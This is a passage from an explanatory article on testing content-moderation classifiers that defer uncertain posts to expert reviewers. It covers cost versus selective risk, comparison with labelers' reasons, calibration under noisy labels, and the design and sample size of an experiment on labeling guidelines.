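The model that catches 40 errors is somewhat better than chance at deferring on its own mistakes, since random deferral would catch that many only about one time in 50. But it costs more than a model that never defers. Deferral lowers the total cost only if more than a quarter of the deferred posts would have been errors, and here a fifth would have been. A team that looks only at selective risk would see it fall from 15% to 13.75% and miss the higher cost.

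The table covers a single level of coverage. To draw the whole curve, the team sorts the posts by the model's confidence, defers the least confident 100, then the next 100, and so on. For the better model, the results might look like this:

| Coverage | Errors in the last 100 posts deferred | Selective risk | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 15.0% | 600 |
| 90% | 52 | 10.9% | 492 |
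| 80% | 38 | 7.5% | 440 |
| 70% | 22 | 5.4% | 452 |
| 60% | 14 | 4.0% | 496 |

Selective risk keeps falling as the model defers more, but total cost is lowest at 80% coverage. Deferring the next 100 posts would add 100 in review costs and save only 88, because those posts contain only 22 errors.

Khurana and colleagues summarize such curves with single numbers, including the highest coverage at which a model still reaches a given accuracy and the area under the accuracy-coverage curve. The area is convenient for ranking methods, but it averages over levels of coverage that the team will never use. If its experts can review a fifth of the queue, the team should compare models near 80% coverage.

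Some chat models and agents either answer or hand the case over, without giving a usable confidence score. The team then gets a single point instead of a curve, and can compare it with the result of deferring the same share of cases at random.

### Comparing deferrals with the labelers' reasons

To learn why a model defers on the wrong posts, the team has ordinary labelers work through the test posts under the usual guideline, with its reason codes. It also makes the model give its best answer to the posts it deferred on. The team can then compare the posts labelers didn't decide, the posts the model defers on, and the posts the model gets wrong.

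These made-up figures belong to the model that caught only 40 errors:

| Labelers' reason for not deciding | Posts | Model defers | Model would get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWO READINGS | 60 | 45 | 22 |
| KNOWLEDGE | 70 | 63 | 6 |
| MISSING | 30 | 22 | 9 |
| RULES | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| DISTRESS | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| None (labelers decided) | 800 | 40 | 105 |

The model has learned to predict when a labeler would hesitate. It defers on 63 of the 70 posts that labelers lacked the knowledge to judge, although it would get 64 of the 70 right. Reviewing those 63 posts prevents at most six errors, which would justify only 24 reviews. The model also defers on nearly all the distressing posts, even though most are blatant violations. But 105 of its 150 errors are on the 800 posts that labelers decided without hesitation, and it defers on only 40 of those posts.

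The team may still want all 20 RULES posts handed over, since an expert has to supply the missing rule.

Each common failure leaves its own pattern:

| Failure | Sign in the test | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of labelers' ignorance | Deferrals match the labelers' escalations, but the model would get most of those posts right | A training target that predicts escalation |
| Confidence on dropped items | The model decides most posts that labelers skipped or marked unsure, and gets many wrong | Training data that left those posts out |
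| Deferral on one topic or dialect | One group of posts has a much higher deferral rate but no more errors | Labelers with different thresholds |
| Refusal of everything hard | The model defers on nearly all its errors and on many more posts it would get right | A penalty for errors that is too high, or "I don't know" targets from a weaker model |

The dialect pattern is easy to miss because it hardly affects the overall figures. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 posts are in Portuguese, and the model defers on 60 of them and on 140 of the other 900. If it answered every post, it would get 12 of the Portuguese posts wrong and 138 of the others. Its error rate is slightly lower in Portuguese (12% against 15%), but its deferral rate is almost four times as high. Translating some posts and running both versions through the model would show whether the language itself triggers the deferral.

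Labelers' doubts are a poor standard for judging when a model should defer, because a classifier's uncertainty can be quite different from its labelers', as *The Interaction Between Supervised Learning and Crowdsourcing* (2010) reports. *Know What Not To Know* (2023), a study of how users perceive a system that abstains, used labelers' doubts to choose when the system would abstain. It asked 30 crowdworkers whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket, and picked the phrases with the most "don't know / unsure" answers. The correct answers were known, because the phrases came from people describing a product they wanted. This method suits a study of users, but a test of a model that used it would reward the model for copying labelers' ignorance.

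The reasons in the log may be wrong too. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes a labeler who couldn't tell whether a product was a movie or a video game. The colleagues she asked weren't sure either, and one advised her to skip the task because low accuracy and low hourly counts led to closer scrutiny. Under the moderation team's guideline, that item would belong with TWO READINGS or KNOWLEDGE, but if skipped, it would be logged with broken links. Reading a few dozen skipped posts should show how often this happens.

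The team should also keep posts that the experts can't label. For *PolERo* (2026), a dataset of evasive answers by Romanian politicians, labelers could tag an item as borderline or lacking context. An expert then either chose a label or removed the item. Removing such items makes the dataset cleaner, but a test set without them can't be used to check whether a model recognizes them.

### Calibration on the posts labelers found hard

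A model can be calibrated on average but overconfident on the posts that labelers wouldn't decide. In the table of reasons, the model is right on 695 of the 800 posts that labelers decided (86.9%) and on 155 of the other 200 (77.5%). If its average confidence is 85% in both groups, it matches its overall accuracy exactly but is overconfident by 7.5 percentage points on those 200 posts.

Khurana and colleagues trained hate speech models on soft labels. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better on posts that labelers agreed on than on disputed ones.

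The team should therefore measure calibration separately on the hard posts, and it needs expert labels to do so, because ordinary labels are least reliable there. In *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), five people checked claims in AI-written answers against news articles. They labeled each claim and could also mark that they were uncertain, with a promise that they would not be penalized for it. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.68 on claims that nobody marked as uncertain and 0.38 on claims that at least one person did. *VeriTrail* compares these figures with 0.55 and 0.21 in an earlier study. Some disagreements were mistakes, and others were reasonable differences of interpretation.

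The choice of test labels can reverse the ranking of two models. On disputed synthetic digits, Pavlovic and colleagues compared a network trained on model-generated labels with one trained on people's soft labels. The first network scored higher when tested against the model-generated labels (88.0% to 59.4%) but lower when tested against people's majority answers (56.3% to 65.1%).

Expert labels don't remove all doubt either. *Identifying Self-Disclosures of Use, Misuse and Addiction in Community-based Social Media Posts* (2023) tested models on novice and expert labels, and found unanimous agreement on only 44% of the expert test set. Models did 15% to 32% better on unanimous items than on disputed ones. When experts disagree about a post, the team can collect labels from several of them and compare the model's probability for each label with the share of experts who chose it.

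If the model turns out to be miscalibrated, the usual remedy is to recalibrate it, which means adjusting its probabilities after training until they match a set of labels. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show how this can backfire when the labels come from fallible people. Let a be the chance that labelers forbid a post that should be allowed, and b the chance that they forbid one that should be forbidden. Among posts with the same model score,

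share labeled forbidden = a + (b − a) × true share forbidden.

Suppose labelers catch only 60% of forbidden posts and wrongly forbid 5% of allowed ones. In a group of posts where 35% are truly forbidden, they will label about 24% as forbidden (0.05 + 0.55 × 0.35). A well-calibrated model gives each of these posts a 65% chance of being allowed, so it defers. After recalibration to the labels, it raises that chance to 76% and allows the post. Collecting more labels or taking a majority vote generally doesn't remove this bias.

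If the team knows a and b, it can solve the equation for the true share: (0.2425 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 0.35. Hanada and Futami estimate a and b from the pattern of agreement among labelers, without knowing any of the correct labels. They tested the method on four datasets with simulated labelers who made errors at fixed rates. The table shows the average gap between the model's probability and the true frequency, in percentage points. Temperature scaling makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by one common factor, while binning replaces similar probabilities with the share of positive labels among them.

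| Dataset | Before | Temperature, raw labels | Temperature, corrected | Binning, raw labels | Binning, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.58 | 12.22 | 3.00 | 9.17 | 0.80 |
| CreditDefault | 8.43 | 12.50 | 5.54 | 9.06 | 1.51 |
| HMDA | 6.44 | 15.33 | 4.44 | 11.39 | 0.79 |
| MEPS | 10.65 | 19.12 | 12.09 | 10.56 | 2.39 |

Recalibrating to the raw labels made the model worse in every case but one, where it made almost no difference. The correction helped in every case except temperature scaling on MEPS.

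Another test used real people's labels for photos of animals and vehicles. Binning on the raw labels cut the calibration error from 2.8 to 0.45 points when measured against the average of those same labels. But the error rose when measured against the reference labels, so a team without them would have wrongly concluded that binning had improved calibration.

The correction assumes that, among posts with the same true label, labelers' error rates don't vary with the model's score, and that labelers make their errors independently. Both assumptions probably fail on hard posts, where people make more mistakes and often make the same ones. The correction may be good enough for most of the queue, but a sample of expert labels is safer for posts that labelers found hard.

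### Testing the guideline itself

These checks describe a finished model but can't show whether the guideline caused its behavior. To test that, the team would randomly assign labelers to different versions of the guideline, train models on the labels from each version, and compare the models' deferrals on the same expert-labeled test set.

The nearest precedent is *Annotation Sensitivity* by Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), who randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a labeling screen for hate speech and offensive language. All five groups labeled the same 3,000 tweets, with three labels per tweet. For each screen, Kern and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model often used for classification, ten times with different random seeds. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on positive labels and the accuracy on negative labels, in a test set that combines labels from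 all five screens.

| Screen | Labeled offensive | Labeled hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions together | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Separate screens, hate first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Separate screens, offense first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offense | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
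| All tweets for offense, then all for hate | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Moving a question to another screen changed the labels by up to seven percentage points and the models' accuracy by up to three. It also changed the models' predictions. For offensive language, agreement between the single-screen model and the other four was 0.68 to 0.75, while those four agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90. This suggests that the single screen had a real effect, but one unusual group of labelers could produce the same pattern, because each screen had only one group and the ten seeds vary only the training.

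None of the screens had an unsure, skip or escalate option, and Kern and colleagues didn't measure deferral. If a change in layout matters this much, adding such an option could matter more, but that is a guess.

The closest test of the "unsure" option itself used simulated labelers. In *Active Learning from Crowds with Unsure Option*, Zhong, Tang and Zhou (2015) gave each of ten labelers an area of expertise in which they were 90% to 100% accurate. Outside it, they either guessed with 50% to 60% accuracy or said "unsure". With the option, the training data had far fewer wrong labels, and a method that also learned from the "unsure" answers produced the most accurate classifier. But these labelers always knew what they didn't know, and real ones may not. Zhong and colleagues also tested five real people, who used the option on 21% to 49% of 1,000 tweets. All five had the option, so there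 was no forced-choice group for comparison. The classifier itself could not abstain.

Other experiments measured how the options given to labelers affect the labels, but not what a model trained on those labels defers on. Han and colleagues compared labeling with and without a skip option. Epping (2023) had 200 people choose between two labels and another 200 give probabilities. Individuals were 66.3% accurate in both groups, but the crowd's combined label was right 82.9% of the time with choices and 88.2% with probabilities.

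Takeoka, Dong and Oyamada (2020), in *Learning with Unsure Responses*, trained classifiers but varied how they handled the "unsure" answers after collecting them. Their method pulls the boundary between two classes toward the items that people were unsure about. In a simulation, this raised AUROC for one type of classifier from 0.76 to as much as 0.80. The method assumes that unsure items lie near the boundary, which was only mildly true in their own data on dogs and wolves, where the 40% of images closest to the boundary had 51% of the "unsure" answers.

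No published experiment appears to have varied the unsure, skip or escalate options given to real labelers and then measured what a model trained on their labels defers on.

### Designing the missing experiment

The versions should differ in only one feature. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) did this in a study of people who correct boxes around objects in images. It randomly assigned them to one of two screens, which differed only in whether colored borders marked the boxes with high model uncertainty. The moderation team's baseline would be forced choice, and each other version would add one option.

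The effort each option takes is harder to hold constant. Beck (2025) found in *Improving Annotation Quality* that people corrected fewer errors in AI-generated labels when flagging an error also required them to supply the right value. If escalating a post takes three clicks and marking it unsure takes one, the difference in clicks could affect the test's results along with the options themselves. Beck also found that people became slightly less likely to label a text hateful or offensive as they worked through the task, so each labeler should get the posts in a different random order.

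The escalation version adds expert labels that the other versions don't have, which affects the budget. The team can give every version the same number of posts to see what the escalation option does, or the same total budget to see whether the option is worth the money. It should also use the same deferral rule for all the models. Applying the 75% threshold shows how often each model would defer in practice, and fixing coverage at 80% shows which model is better at choosing the posts to hand over.

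The number of labeler groups is probably the most important part of the sample size. Two models trained under the same guideline will differ because different people labeled their data. Random seeds add more variation. In Pavlovic and colleagues' study, accuracy on disputed digits had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 3 percentage points across six seeds. One model per guideline version is therefore not enough.

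To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in deferral rates between two versions of a guideline, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about seven separate groups of labelers per version, with one model trained on each group's labels. This assumes that the deferral rates of models trained under the same guideline have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 2,250 training posts per group, as in Kern and colleagues' study, and one label per post, two versions require 31,500 labels, or 630 labelers at 50 posts each. Comparing all three options with forced choice requires four versions, and so 63,000 labels and 1,260 labelers. Collecting three labels per post would triple these figures, though it might also make the models more alike and reduce the number of groups needed.

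The common test set also has to be large enough. To distinguish a selective risk of 7.5% from one of 10% at 80% coverage, the team needs about 2,500 expert-labeled posts if the two models' errors are unrelated. Models trained on the same posts share many errors, which reduces the number needed. If one model gives a wrong label while the other labels correctly or defers on only 4% of the posts, about 800 posts are enough.

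Breaking the results down by reason requires more posts of the rarer kinds. For example, detecting a rise in deferrals from 50% to 65% on RULES posts takes about 170 of them. If 2% of posts fall under that code, the team would have to label about 8,500 randomly sampled posts to get that many. The team can label fewer posts by oversampling those that labelers didn't decide, then weighting them down when calculating overall rates.

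The standard deviation of 3 points is an assumption, and the number of groups needed depends heavily on it. The team would need four groups per version if it were 2 points and 17 if it were 5. Before committing to the full test, the team can roughly estimate the standard deviation by training a handful of models under its current guideline, each on labels from different people.
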